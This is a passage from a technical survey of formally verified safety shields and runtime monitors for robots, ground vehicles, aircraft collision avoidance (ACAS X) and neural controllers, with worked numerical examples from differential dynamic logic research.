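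Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, shielded a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Their perception network outputs a set of possible positions, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. The set would contain the true position with a chosen probability if the shielded robot saw the same mix of images as in the calibration data. They could not guarantee that the mix would be the same, and left the safety proof for future work.

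*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this dependence on the controller by estimating, with confidence intervals, how often the network gives each output in each true state. These rates do not depend on how often the agent visits a state. The shield combines them with the history of actions and outputs to bound the probability of being in each state.

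In the paper's worked example, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 40% and 60%, and otherwise in state 2. The shield receives an output that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. The probability of state 1 is then between 54% and 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires a probability of at least 60%, it blocks the action because the probability could be as low as 54%. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 73% and permit the action.

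Their guarantee weakens quickly over time. If each permitted action is safe with at least 95% probability, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The guarantee also covers only systems with a finite number of states, so a continuous system needs a further approximation.

The experiments on the taxiing task ran for 20 steps. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action. Each shield used the setting that gave it the fewest failures.

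| Perception data | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier taxiing research | Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Earlier taxiing research | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Scarbro and colleagues' simulation | Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Scarbro and colleagues' simulation | Intervals | 32% | 46% | 22% |

These failure rates are far too high for a real aircraft. The stuck runs correspond to µlearning's problem with incompatible models. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck system could take another reading, halt or alert a human operator, but they did not model any of these responses. A dL proof that halting is safe from every position consistent with the estimate would make halting a verified fallback.

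Better statistics can reduce the number of blocked actions only up to a point. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a lower bound on the errors of any runtime filter whose observations only partly distinguish the situations it must treat differently.

All the statistical bounds also assume that the camera keeps producing images like those in the calibration data. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) notes that they can fail on unfamiliar images, and describes a safety filter whose margin grows with the perception network's measured uncertainty. In fog, for example, the margin should widen even if no one has recorded fog beforehand. This works only if the uncertainty estimate rises on unfamiliar images, which a proof about the vehicle's motion cannot establish.

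## Ground robots: carrying the proof down to machine code

A dL monitor computes with exact real numbers, but a processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The processor may round a result or lose its leading digits, and either error can make the monitor accept an unsafe action. Platzer points out that even a correct monitor formula can therefore produce errors when a computer runs it, and introduces VeriPhy, a tool that compiles dL monitors into machine code along with a chain of proofs. VeriPhy's main test cases are ground robots, for which dL researchers had already worked out several definitions of safety.

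### Never colliding, or never colliding while moving

No controller can guarantee that a robot will never be in a collision, because someone may run into it while it stands still. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines four kinds of safety and gives a controller proved to satisfy each. The robots drive forward along circular arcs and may take up to T seconds between decisions.

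The distances below are for a robot moving at 1 m/s that can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds. Moving obstacles have a top speed of 1 m/s. In the passive friendly case, they react within 0.5 seconds and can also brake at 1 m/s².

| Kind of safety | Guarantee | Assumptions about obstacles | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The robot never hits anything | They never move | 0.60 m |
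| Passive | The robot never hits anything while it is moving | Known top speed | 1.70 m |
| Passive friendly | Passive safety, and a stopped robot leaves obstacles room to stop too | Known top speed, reaction time and braking rate | 2.70 m |
| Passive orientation | Passive safety for obstacles within the sensors' view | Known top speed | 1.70 m from visible obstacles |

The static distance comes from the same formula as the simple train's. For passive safety, the robot must add the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot reacts and brakes. If W is the obstacle's top speed, this added distance is W(T + (v + AT)/B), or 1.10 m in the example. (The paper's table for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones, so the 1.70 m total comes from the paper's formula.) When the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, the robot may accelerate from speeds up to 1.48 m/s if obstacles are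 stationary, but only up to 0.77 m/s if they can move.

Passive safety still lets the robot stop right in front of a vehicle that can no longer avoid it. Passive friendly safety rules this out. Its proof needs a "some run" formula, which states that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in time. Passive orientation safety is for robots that can't see in every direction. Under ordinary passive safety, a robot would have to stop for a person close behind it, even if it could drive away.

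A robot that never moves can satisfy all four definitions in most settings. Mitsch and his co-authors therefore also proved that their robot can reach a waypoint on a straight path and get through an intersection. The intersection proof assumes that the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed, since otherwise it could block the way forever.

### A shield for a corridor robot

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, explain their tool with a simpler robot that drives straight towards an obstacle at distance d. It can change its speed v instantly, up to a maximum of V:

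```
Ctrl  ≡  ((?(d ≥ TV); v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V)) ∪ v := 0); t := 0
Plant ≡  {d' = −v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}
Safe  ≡  d ≥ 0
```

The robot may drive only if a whole cycle at full speed would not take it past the obstacle. It may always stop. The engineer proves this model safe in KeYmaera X, and VeriPhy then uses ModelPlex to build a shield, which the paper calls a sandbox:

```
1   read the sensors and check Init
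2   repeat until told to stop:
3       proposal := untrusted controller
4       if ControllerMonitor is definitely true:  command := proposal
5       else:  command := fallback
6       send the command to the motors
7       read the sensors
8       if PlantMonitor is not definitely true:  report a violation and leave the loop
```

The controller monitor accepts a new speed v⁺ if d ≥ TV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V, or if v⁺ = 0. It also checks that the controller has reset the clock and has not changed the distance reading.

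The plant monitor is the looser kind of model monitor, which checks that the state is in a region from the safety proof instead of checking the exact motion. It requires 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T and d⁺ ≥ v(T − t⁺), so the robot must have enough room to keep its speed until the cycle's time limit. At 25 cm/s with a limit of 0.22 seconds, a distance reading taken after 0.2 seconds must be at least 0.5 cm. If an obstacle jumps from 60 cm away to 30 cm during a cycle, the equation d' = −v is wrong, but the monitor raises no alarm because the robot is in no danger.

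VeriPhy writes the whole shield as a hybrid program, and KeYmaera X proves that the program is safe whatever the untrusted controller proposes. The proof uses the guarantees of the two monitors and the controller monitor's acceptance of every command the fallback can issue. If the plant monitor's check fails, the theorem no longer applies, and the program hands control to other code that may try to recover but is not guaranteed to succeed.

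### Arithmetic that can answer "unknown"

Suppose a programmer writes the corridor robot's monitor by hand and stores distances in whole centimetres. With T = 220 ms and V = 25 cm/s, TV is 5.5 cm, but integer division truncates this to 5. If the obstacle is 5.2 cm away, the stored distance is also 5. The check 5 ≥ 5 passes, so the monitor lets the robot drive at full speed, and the robot hits the obstacle after 5.2 cm.

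Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Here TV becomes the interval from 5 to 6. The condition d ≥ TV is definitely true only if the lower bound for d is at least the upper bound for TV, and definitely false only if the upper bound for d is below the lower bound for TV. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and line 5 of the shield uses the fallback.

| True distance | Safe to drive | Fractions dropped | Interval for d | Interval answer | Action |
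|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 cm | No | Accepts nothing but stopping | 3 to 4 | False | Stop |
| 5.2 cm | No | Accepts full speed | 5 to 6 | Unknown | Stop |
| 5.8 cm | Yes | Accepts full speed | 5 to 6 | Unknown | Stop |
| 6.3 cm | Yes | Accepts full speed | 6 to 7 | True | Drive |

The drawback is a false alarm at every distance from 5.5 cm up to 6 cm. Smaller units narrow this range. Bohrer and colleagues measured time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, which makes TV exactly 220 × 250 = 55,000 µm. The longest distance in their experiments, 75 cm, takes up only 20 of the 32 available bits.

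With such units, rounding causes no false alarms, because VeriPhy's formulas contain only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which turn whole numbers into whole numbers. The remaining danger is a result too large for 32 bits. For example, a monitor might check whether a car can stop in time by testing 2Bd ≥ v², where B is the braking rate, d the distance left and v the speed. If the car is travelling at 50,000 mm/s, can brake at 5,000 mm/s² and has 10,000 mm left, the left side is 100 million and the right side is 2.5 billion, so the test should fail. But the largest signed 32-bit number is about 2.1 billion, and on most processors the square wraps around to about −1.8 billion. The test then passes, although the car needs 250 m to stop and has only 10 m left.

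VeriPhy calculates in 64 bits, detects that the result doesn't fit and treats the result's upper bound as infinite. The monitor then can't confirm that the car has enough room, so the fallback brakes. Larger units would prevent the overflow but bring back the rounding seen in the centimetre example.

Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover, that a definite answer from interval arithmetic always agrees with the exact one. They could not prove this in KeYmaera X, which does not support proofs about the meaning of dL formulas.

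The compiled program treats each sensor reading as an interval of zero width, so the proof assumes exact sensors. The robot's laser could be off by 3 cm in either direction. If the intervals included this error, the robot could drive only with a reading of at least 8.5 cm, instead of 5.5 cm. The paper mentions that wider intervals are possible, but the experiments used a safety margin of about 3 cm to cover sensor and motor errors together.

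### From the shield to the processor

For the last steps, VeriPhy uses CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof in another theorem prover, HOL4.

| Stage | Theorem | Prover | What must still be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The envelope keeps the model safe | KeYmaera X | The solver for real arithmetic |
| Shield | The monitors and fallback keep the model safe with any controller | KeYmaera X | The same solver |
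| Proof check | The checker accepts only true dL formulas, if the arithmetic is right | Isabelle/HOL | The parser, the solver and a translation by hand into HOL4 |
| Intervals | Definite answers agree with exact arithmetic | Isabelle/HOL | The prover's core |
| CakeML program | The program behaves like the shield | HOL4 | The sensor and motor drivers |
| Machine code | The compiled code behaves like the CakeML program | HOL4 | The compiler's standard assumptions, and enough memory |

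The proof check guards against mistakes in KeYmaera X. KeYmaera X exports its proof, and a separate program, itself proved correct, rechecks every step. The shields' proofs have about 200,000 steps, which would take days to check inside Isabelle/HOL. A compiled version of the checker checks the corridor robot's proof in 6.5 seconds. To compile it, the researchers had to rewrite its definitions in HOL4 by hand. Hupel and Nipkow (2018), in *A Verified Compiler from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML*, automated this kind of translation with a proof of correctness, but according to the VeriPhy paper their compiler could not yet produce machine code.

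The checker accepts the solver's arithmetic in each proof without checking it, so a wrong answer could make an unsafe model look safe, and every later stage would preserve the mistake. Solvers that justify their answers exist, but they were too slow for proofs of this size. Developers can often extend other parts of KeYmaera X without adding to the code that must be correct. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026), for instance, an untrusted program writes proofs about continuous motion and KeYmaera X checks them.

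The drivers are the weakest part of the guarantee, because the user writes them and no prover checks them. VeriPhy needs six external functions, including one that reads the sensors and one that commands the motors. About 150 lines of HOL4 specify what these functions should do. The sensor function, for example, must return the true values. A driver that returned an old reading whenever the sensor timed out would break the guarantee, even though the program would compile and run normally. The guarantee also requires that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the shield's memory, which VeriPhy does not enforce.

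No theorem guarantees that a cycle finishes within T seconds, either. The program clears unused memory after every cycle to keep its running time predictable. The plant monitor reports a violation if a cycle takes too long, but by then the robot may have gone too far. At 25 cm/s, the robot travels 7.5 cm in a 300 ms cycle, 2 cm more than the controller monitor allowed for.

### Tests on a small robot

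The researchers ran the compiled shield on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi. A control cycle took 180 to 220 ms, mostly because the distance sensor's driver was written in Python. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 cm/s under one of two handwritten controllers. One controller stopped in time without the shield's help, while the other sped up to maximum speed near the obstacle.

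The monitor never overrode the correct controller. It rejected the faulty controller's commands near the obstacle, and the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped the robot at about 2.6 cm. In a simulation, the faulty controller began commanding full speed at about 50 cm, but the monitor did not intervene until just before the distance fell below TV. The paper reports individual runs and does not say how often the monitor intervened over many trials.

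The simulations also included large sensor disturbances and obstacles that drove at the robot. The plant monitor detected both. According to the text, the fallback kept the robot safe, but the figure's caption mentions a collision caused by the environment. Both statements could be true if an obstacle hit the robot after it had stopped, which passive safety allows.

These tests suggest that the compiled shield is fast and precise enough for a slow robot, but they don't establish how reliable the whole system is. The laser, for example, detected only about 94% of obstacles.

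### Following waypoints on curved roads

A car can't change its speed instantly, and it has to steer. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, used VeriPhy on a vehicle that accelerates, brakes and follows a series of waypoints along lines and arcs. The model describes each waypoint's position (x, y) as seen from the vehicle, with x pointing forwards and y to the left:

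```
Plant ≡  t := 0; {x' = v(ky − 1), y' = −vkx, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
```

Here k is the curvature of the path, or 1 divided by its radius. On a straight road k is 0, and the waypoint approaches the vehicle at speed v. On a curve, the waypoint appears to move around a circle whose centre is to the vehicle's left or right.

No real car follows an arc exactly, so the model allows an error of up to r on either side. This turns the arc into a curved strip and the waypoint into a disc of radius r. Each waypoint also has a minimum and a maximum speed, which apply only when the vehicle reaches the disc. If the vehicle is above the maximum, or would be after the next cycle, it may choose acceleration a only if it has room to slow down in time:

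```
(1 + |k|r)² · (vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − v_max²)/(2B)) + r  ≤  max(|x|, |y|)
```

The expression in the large brackets is the distance that a train in the European train-control model needs to slow down for a speed limit. The factor in front allows for a vehicle on the inside of the curve, which has less distance to cover. Suppose a car moving at 10 m/s is about to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second before a waypoint with a limit of 5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s² and r is 1 m, it needs 18.25 m on a straight road and about 20 m on a curve with a 20 m radius.

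The safety theorem guarantees that the vehicle is within the speed limits whenever it is inside a waypoint's disc, and the invariant used to prove it implies that the vehicle stays in the strip. The model does not include obstacles, so the planner must avoid them by choosing waypoints and speed limits that are safe to follow.

A second theorem is about progress. At any point in the drive, if the vehicle is still moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations takes it to the waypoint at a permitted speed. In the proof, the vehicle first brings its speed within the limits, so the gap between speed and limit keeps shrinking. It then holds that speed, so the distance to the waypoint keeps shrinking. The envelope is therefore permissive enough for the vehicle to complete the route, though an untrusted controller may still fail to do so.

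The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and about 54,000 automatic steps in KeYmaera X, and the finished proof runs in 23 seconds. The progress proof took 589 manual interactions and about 226,000 automatic steps, and it runs in 73 seconds. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reuses the model for driving software but had to prove it again from scratch because newer versions of KeYmaera X lack some of the original proof commands.

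### How often the simulated car left the model

The researchers tested the monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator with its own, more detailed physics. They set r to 1 m and used three courses: a rectangular one with medium turns, one with tight turns, and a fast one called Clover with long, wide curves. One controller could only steer hard left or hard right. Three others, PD1 to PD3, steered in proportion to the car's error. Amateur human drivers provided a comparison. The table gives the share of plant-monitor checks that failed, with the average speed in brackets.

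| Driver | Rectangle | Tight turns | Clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left or right | 36.8% (4.3 m/s) | 18.6% (3.8 m/s) | Did not finish |
| PD1 | 8.2% (6.3 m/s) | 4.0% (4.0 m/s) | 66% (29.5 m/s) |
| PD2 | 8.5% (7.2 m/s) | 6.8% (4.4 m/s) | 66% (29.5 m/s) |
| PD3 | 14% (12.6 m/s) | 11% (4.7 m/s) | 66% (29.5 m/s) |
| Human | 41.3% (9.9 m/s) | 21.1% (9.7 m/s) | 48% (28.9 m/s) |

The controller monitor failed much less often, in 0.1% to 4.7% of checks. Most alarms therefore came from the car's motion not matching the model, rather than from the controller choosing a forbidden acceleration. Among the three PD controllers, faster driving came with more mismatches on the first two courses. On Clover, the cars strayed too far from the ideal curve at high speed.

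The paper reports no safety violations and concludes that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. They do for the PD controllers on the two slower courses. On Clover, the plant monitor failed in about two checks out of three, so the lack of violations there can't be attributed to the proof. The fallback is supposed to brake after each failure, which is hard to reconcile with an average speed of 29.5 m/s. The monitor may have only recorded failures in those runs, as it presumably did for the human drivers.

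A larger r would probably cause fewer alarms, but the car would need a wider strip of clear road. The alternative is a more realistic model, which would be harder to prove safe. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project summary by Rose Bohrer, mentions later work that uses games between a controller and its environment to make verified execution more robust and extend it to more kinds of models.

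### Verified compilation or generated C

Most engineers would take the simpler approach of having a tool generate C code for the monitor and compiling it with an ordinary compiler. SPIRAL, a program that searches for fast ways to do numerical calculations, can generate this code for the passive-safety test of Mitsch and his co-authors. One version of the code returns only "safe" or "unsafe". Another tracks rounding errors as it runs and returns a third answer when it can't decide, much like VeriPhy's "unknown". Neither version comes with a proof that it matches the formula.

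*HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) supplies most of that proof. SPIRAL still generates the steps for rearranging the calculation, but the theorem prover Coq checks each one, so an incorrect step makes compilation fail instead of producing a wrong monitor. HELIX outputs a program in LLVM IR, a low-level language that standard compilers turn into machine code for many kinds of processor.

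HELIX uses 64-bit floating-point numbers, which round most results. For speeds up to 20 m/s and positions within 5 km of the origin, its analysis limits the rounding error to 2 × 10⁻¹³ m on one side of the comparison and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ m on the other. The program therefore returns "safe" only if the measured distance exceeds the required one by more than the sum, 1.11 × 10⁻¹² m, which is far smaller than an atom. It may stop the robot unnecessarily within that margin, but it never accepts a state that the exact formula rejects.

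This is much more precise than using 32-bit integers, but HELIX covers less of the system than VeriPhy. It compiles only the test, not the loop that reads sensors and switches to the fallback. It relies on KeYmaera X's safety proof of the formula without rechecking it, and no verified compiler yet turns its LLVM IR into machine code. The theorem also applies only to this monitor. Much of HELIX is reusable, but a new monitor would need its own error analysis and some manual proof.

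A method that takes less work keeps the ordinary C generator and checks each program it produces. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, did this for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. Their tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the monitor's specification and the compiled C code, in LLVM form, react identically to every sequence of inputs. It also proves that the code can't crash, or that it crashes only where the specification does.

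CopilotVerifier found several bugs in Copilot's C generator, including unsafe uses of memory. In one case, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 while the specification gave it as 0. The team built the tool in just under a year, whereas projects such as CakeML took several people many years. But the tool proves only that the code matches its specification. For a robot, the specification would still have to come from a safety proof, such as one in dL, and the drivers would remain unverified, as they are in VeriPhy.

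## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking an optimised system against a proof

A dL proof can also test a controller that someone else has already built. ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed TCAS, the system on today's airliners. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot how fast to climb or descend. It takes this advice from a table of scores that an optimisation program computed in advance. The table covers hundreds of billions of situations, so nobody can confirm by reading it that all the advice is safe, and the same problem arises with a learned controller.

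After a mid-air collision near Washington, D.C., in January 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory (The Air Current). A House bill would require aircraft that must now carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, according to a House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee summary (2026). In late July, lawmakers still had to reconcile the House and Senate measures (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

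### How the table is made

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, the kind of model that reinforcement learning uses, and divided the possible heights, speeds and distances into a grid. The model assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, and a small penalty to each advisory, because frequent alerts distract pilots. Dynamic programming then scores every advisory in every grid state by its expected value over all possible futures. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points and picks the advisory with the best score, using some extra rules.

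There are 16 ordinary advisories, all of them vertical. Each sets a limit in one direction, and the designers assume a reaction time and a minimum acceleration for the pilot. These are four of them, with g standing for the acceleration of gravity:

| Advisory | Permitted vertical speed | Pilot reacts within | Pilot accelerates at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | No climbing | 5 s | g/4 or more |
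| Do not descend | No descending | 5 s | g/4 or more |
| Climb | At least 1,500 ft/min upwards | 5 s | g/4 or more |
| Strengthen climb | At least 2,500 ft/min upwards | 3 s | g/3 or more |

Evidence for such systems usually consists of averages. In simulations by the NTSB (2026), for example, a version of ACAS X for helicopters reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than half. An average like this doesn't show when the advice is wrong.

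### Deriving the region where a climb is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) derived a safe region for each advisory. This region is the set of positions and speeds from which every pilot who follows the advisory avoids a near mid-air collision. Without trying to model the table, they then checked whether it gives each advisory only inside its region.

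Suppose ACAS X advises the pilot to climb at a rate of at least u. The lowest path that still complies accelerates upwards at exactly the minimum rate a until the climb rate reaches u, and then holds that rate. If v is the present climb rate, the height gained after t seconds is n(t):

```
n(t) = vt + at²/2              for 0 ≤ t < (u − v)/a
n(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a)      from then on

Safe ≡ ∀t≥0 ( |r − ct| > 500 ft  ∨  n(t) − h > 100 ft )
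```

r is the horizontal distance, c is the closing speed and h is the intruder's height above the aircraft. The intruder flies in a straight line, and all vertical speeds are relative to it. At every moment, the two aircraft must be more than 500 ft apart horizontally, or the lowest compliant path must be more than 100 ft above the intruder. A pilot who climbs harder ends up higher, so checking the lowest path is enough to cover every compliant path.

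Before reacting, the pilot may be doing the opposite of what the advisory requires. The lowest path then begins with a downward acceleration b for the whole delay, and the climb starts from a lower height and a worse speed. For two aircraft in level flight at the same height, closing head-on at 800 ft/s, an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min must come at these distances:

| Pilot's response | Time to get 100 ft above | Distance needed |
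|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.6 s | 4,950 ft |
| After 5 s of level flight | 10.6 s | 8,950 ft |
| After 5 s of accelerating downwards at g/6 | 18.3 s | 15,200 ft |

In encounters that aren't head-on, the intruder's path through the protected zone is shorter. If the path passes 300 ft to one side, the aircraft are too close horizontally only within 400 ft of the nearest point, since 300² + 400² = 500².

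The safe region is also the loop invariant, so the proof covers any sequence of advisories that each pass the test. But the region's formula refers to every future time, which makes it too slow to evaluate billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore followed the corners of the protected zone along the lowest path and wrote the region's boundary as ordinary inequalities. They proved the two versions equivalent in KeYmaera X. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) used this replacement as a test case for rewriting a model while carrying over its safety proof.

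### Advice that a later advisory can correct

The ACAS X designers told Jeannin and colleagues that this standard was too strict. To avoid disturbing pilots, ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows. Jeannin and colleagues therefore called an advisory safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

Two aircraft are in level flight at the same height, 15 seconds before they come within 500 ft of each other horizontally. The advisory "Do not descend" is not safe, because a pilot can comply by staying level and have a near mid-air collision. But it is safeable, because ACAS X can order a climb at 2,500 ft/min five seconds later. Even if the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft is 100 ft above the intruder 7.4 seconds after the order, more than two seconds before they come within 500 ft horizontally.

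In general, the first advisory permits many paths, so the proof also needs upper limits on the pilot's acceleration and climb rate. For an upward advisory, the test passes if the strongest climb works from the lowest point the aircraft could have reached when the correction begins, or if the strongest descent works from the highest. This is stricter than necessary because the test requires one correction chosen in advance, whereas ACAS X can choose the correction based on the path the pilot takes.

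### Comparing the regions with the table

Jeannin and colleagues checked version 13 of the table at every grid point. The grid has 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 previous-advisory states, which makes 648 billion points. They repeated the check for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, and the work took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

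They counted a disagreement only if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed. If no advisory passed, they counted the state as unresolvable. Four of the results appear below. "Free acceleration" is how hard the pilot might accelerate in the wrong direction before reacting.

| Test | Pilot's delay | Free acceleration | Disagreements | Unresolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
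| Safe | None | Almost none | 15.38 billion | 10.42 billion |
| Safe | 5 s | g/2 | 15.33 billion | 13.46 billion |
| Safeable, correction after 7 s | 5 s | Almost none | 31.6 million | 11.64 billion |
| Safeable, correction after 7 s | 5 s | g/2 | 898.7 million | 14.23 billion |

Allowing for corrections removed most of the disagreements. The stricter test covered only states with no previous advisory, and its rate of disagreement is unclear because the count of those states is inconsistent. The paper puts it at about 196 billion, but the grid sizes give 19.7 billion, which is fewer than the disagreements and unresolvable states combined.

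In one disagreement, the aircraft was climbing at 1,980 ft/min towards an intruder 600 ft above it and 4,000 ft away, which was descending at 1,500 ft/min. They were closing horizontally at 200 ft/s. If both had continued, they would have reached the same height while still about 1,900 ft apart, and the aircraft would have been 560 ft above the intruder when they passed. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who levelled off at g/4 would have climbed only another 68 ft, and the intruder would have passed about 30 ft overhead. The advice would have caused a near mid-air collision unless a later advisory corrected it.

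In a second encounter, no later advisory could have corrected the table's initial advice. An intruder 300 ft above the aircraft was descending at 3,000 ft/min, the aircraft was descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the table advised the aircraft to maintain its descent. Even the strongest descent advisory requires only 2,500 ft/min, which is too slow to stay clear of the intruder. An initial advisory to climb would have left time to escape safely.

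The developers had independently found the "do not climb" problem in simulations and were correcting it in a later version. They also ran many of the other disagreements through the full system, and its later advisories resolved many of them. Jeannin and colleagues turned the disagreements on the safeable test into short encounters for further testing.

A disagreement does not prove that the advice is dangerous, because the regions leave out some safe states. Agreement at every grid point also does not verify ACAS X, because real encounters mostly fall between the points.

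### Treating the intruder as an opponent

Assuming that the intruder flies straight throughout makes a proof easier, but it is unrealistic. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) uses differential game logic, an extension of dL with two players, to let the intruder manoeuvre.

In dL, the formula `[α] Safe` is true only if the system stays safe under every possible choice. If both pilots could choose any acceleration, the formula would be false, because the pilot receiving the advisory might do nothing. In the game, the formula instead means that this pilot has a strategy that avoids a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does. The opponent, who controls the intruder, also chooses the advisory, so the proof covers every advisory that passes the test.

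In the first game with a vertically manoeuvring intruder, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a limit k. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot cannot react to each change. The pilot wins by accelerating at a + k until the relative climb rate reaches the target, and at k after that. The intruder can cancel at most k of this, so until the aircraft reaches the target rate, its acceleration relative to the intruder is at least a. The region from the 2016 proof therefore applies unchanged.

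The pilot's task changes, however. The 2016 theorem covers every pilot who complies, while the 2022 theorem guarantees only that some way of flying works. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and the intruder then accelerates upwards at g/8. A pilot who obeys "climb at 1,500 ft/min" by accelerating at g/4 and then holding that rate never gets more than 39 ft above the intruder. The winning strategy requires accelerating upwards at 3g/8 at first and g/8 afterwards. Accelerating at g/8 adds about 2,400 ft/min to the climb rate every ten seconds, which an airliner could not keep up for long.

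Later models let the pilot change acceleration when the relative climb rate crosses a limit. The most complete model also includes safeable advisories. It requires k to be less than half the difference between the largest and smallest accelerations that count as compliance. These are typically g/2 and g/4, so the intruder's acceleration must stay below g/8. The pilot may also estimate k and revise the estimate, much as Feng and colleagues' aircraft infers whether an intruder follows ACAS X, but the proof uses the worst case.

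In another model, the intruder can vary the closing speed but cannot turn back. Suppose a level intruder is 200 ft below and the advisory is "do not descend at more than 500 ft/min". The aircraft could be within 100 ft of the intruder's height after 12 seconds, so the advisory is safe only if the intruder is certain to have passed by then. If the intruder can slow down, that is no longer certain. Cleaveland and colleagues left combining horizontal manoeuvres with safeable advisories for future work.

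They also proved that a safeable advisory can always be followed by a safe one, which Jeannin and colleagues had only argued informally. If this were false, the model could run out of permitted advisories, like the train with no braking branch. But the formula as printed allows the later advisory to require any climb rate, whereas the strongest real advisory requires 2,500 ft/min.

### Pilots and sensors outside the model

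Jeannin and colleagues' model discards any run in which the pilot fails to comply after the permitted delay, but real pilots sometimes have a reason not to comply. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. According to *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026), the system on one aircraft commanded a climb at 21:34:56 while the crew was descending as the controller had instructed. A theorem that assumes compliance does not cover that flight. The models for safeable advisories and for games also assume that the pilot responds immediately.

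The comparison with the table assumed exact positions and speeds. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) cites FAA guidance that ACAS Xa may give false advisories because of tracking errors, and that an aircraft may briefly track itself as a threat. Collision avoidance systems withhold advisories below certain altitudes. According to AIN (2026), these limits received attention after the Washington collision, and the NTSB wants ACAS X's developers to explore lowering them.

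### Using a region as a test or as a guard

The regions are defined using symbols for the accelerations, delays and zone sizes, so engineers can reuse the regions to test each new version of the table. Such a test can find bad advice before the table is installed on any aircraft. To turn the test into a proof, engineers would have to check whole ranges of states, including the interpolated scores. Jeannin and colleagues planned this as a next step.

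A controller monitor could also use a region during flight to check each advisory before the pilot hears it. If the advisory chosen by the table failed, the monitor could substitute one that passed. The safeable test would suit this better than the stricter test, which would override many mild advisories that ACAS X can correct later. The ECOOP (2016) conference programme lists a talk by Jeannin on runtime verification of ACAS X's advisories.

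The unresolvable states are a bigger obstacle. More than 10 billion grid states have no advisory that passes, so in those states the guard would have no verified fallback and might do best to keep the table's choice. The guard would also need a margin for sensor error. If the measured height difference could be off by 50 ft, the level aircraft in the earlier example would have to start its climb two seconds sooner, or 1,600 ft further away. Unlike a train's brakes, the fallback is a request to a pilot, who may already be following the previous advisory.

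A simpler monitor only reports when another aircraft is already too close. Scott and colleagues applied CopilotVerifier to such a monitor for unmanned aircraft, based on a published definition of the distance they should keep from other traffic. The monitor does not check whether a proposed manoeuvre will maintain that distance.

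## Neural controllers: proving in advance that the monitor would never object

Jeannin and colleagues compared a finished table of advice with regions they had proved safe. Engineers can check a trained neural network in a similar way. A controller monitor derived by ModelPlex identifies which actions the dL proof covers in each state. If the network only ever chooses those actions, the proof applies to the network itself, and the monitor would never reject its choices.

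Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer call this method VerSAILLE in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). A companion procedure, Mosaic, performs the check on the network.

### From unlimited time to a single decision

Suppose a network g drives the simple train. It reads the position x and speed v, and either brakes at 2 m/s² or accelerates at 1 m/s² for one second. Engineers need to know whether any state satisfies all three of these conditions:

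```
x + v²/4 ≤ e   ∧   g(x, v) = accelerate   ∧   x + v + 1/2 + (v + 1)²/4 > e
```

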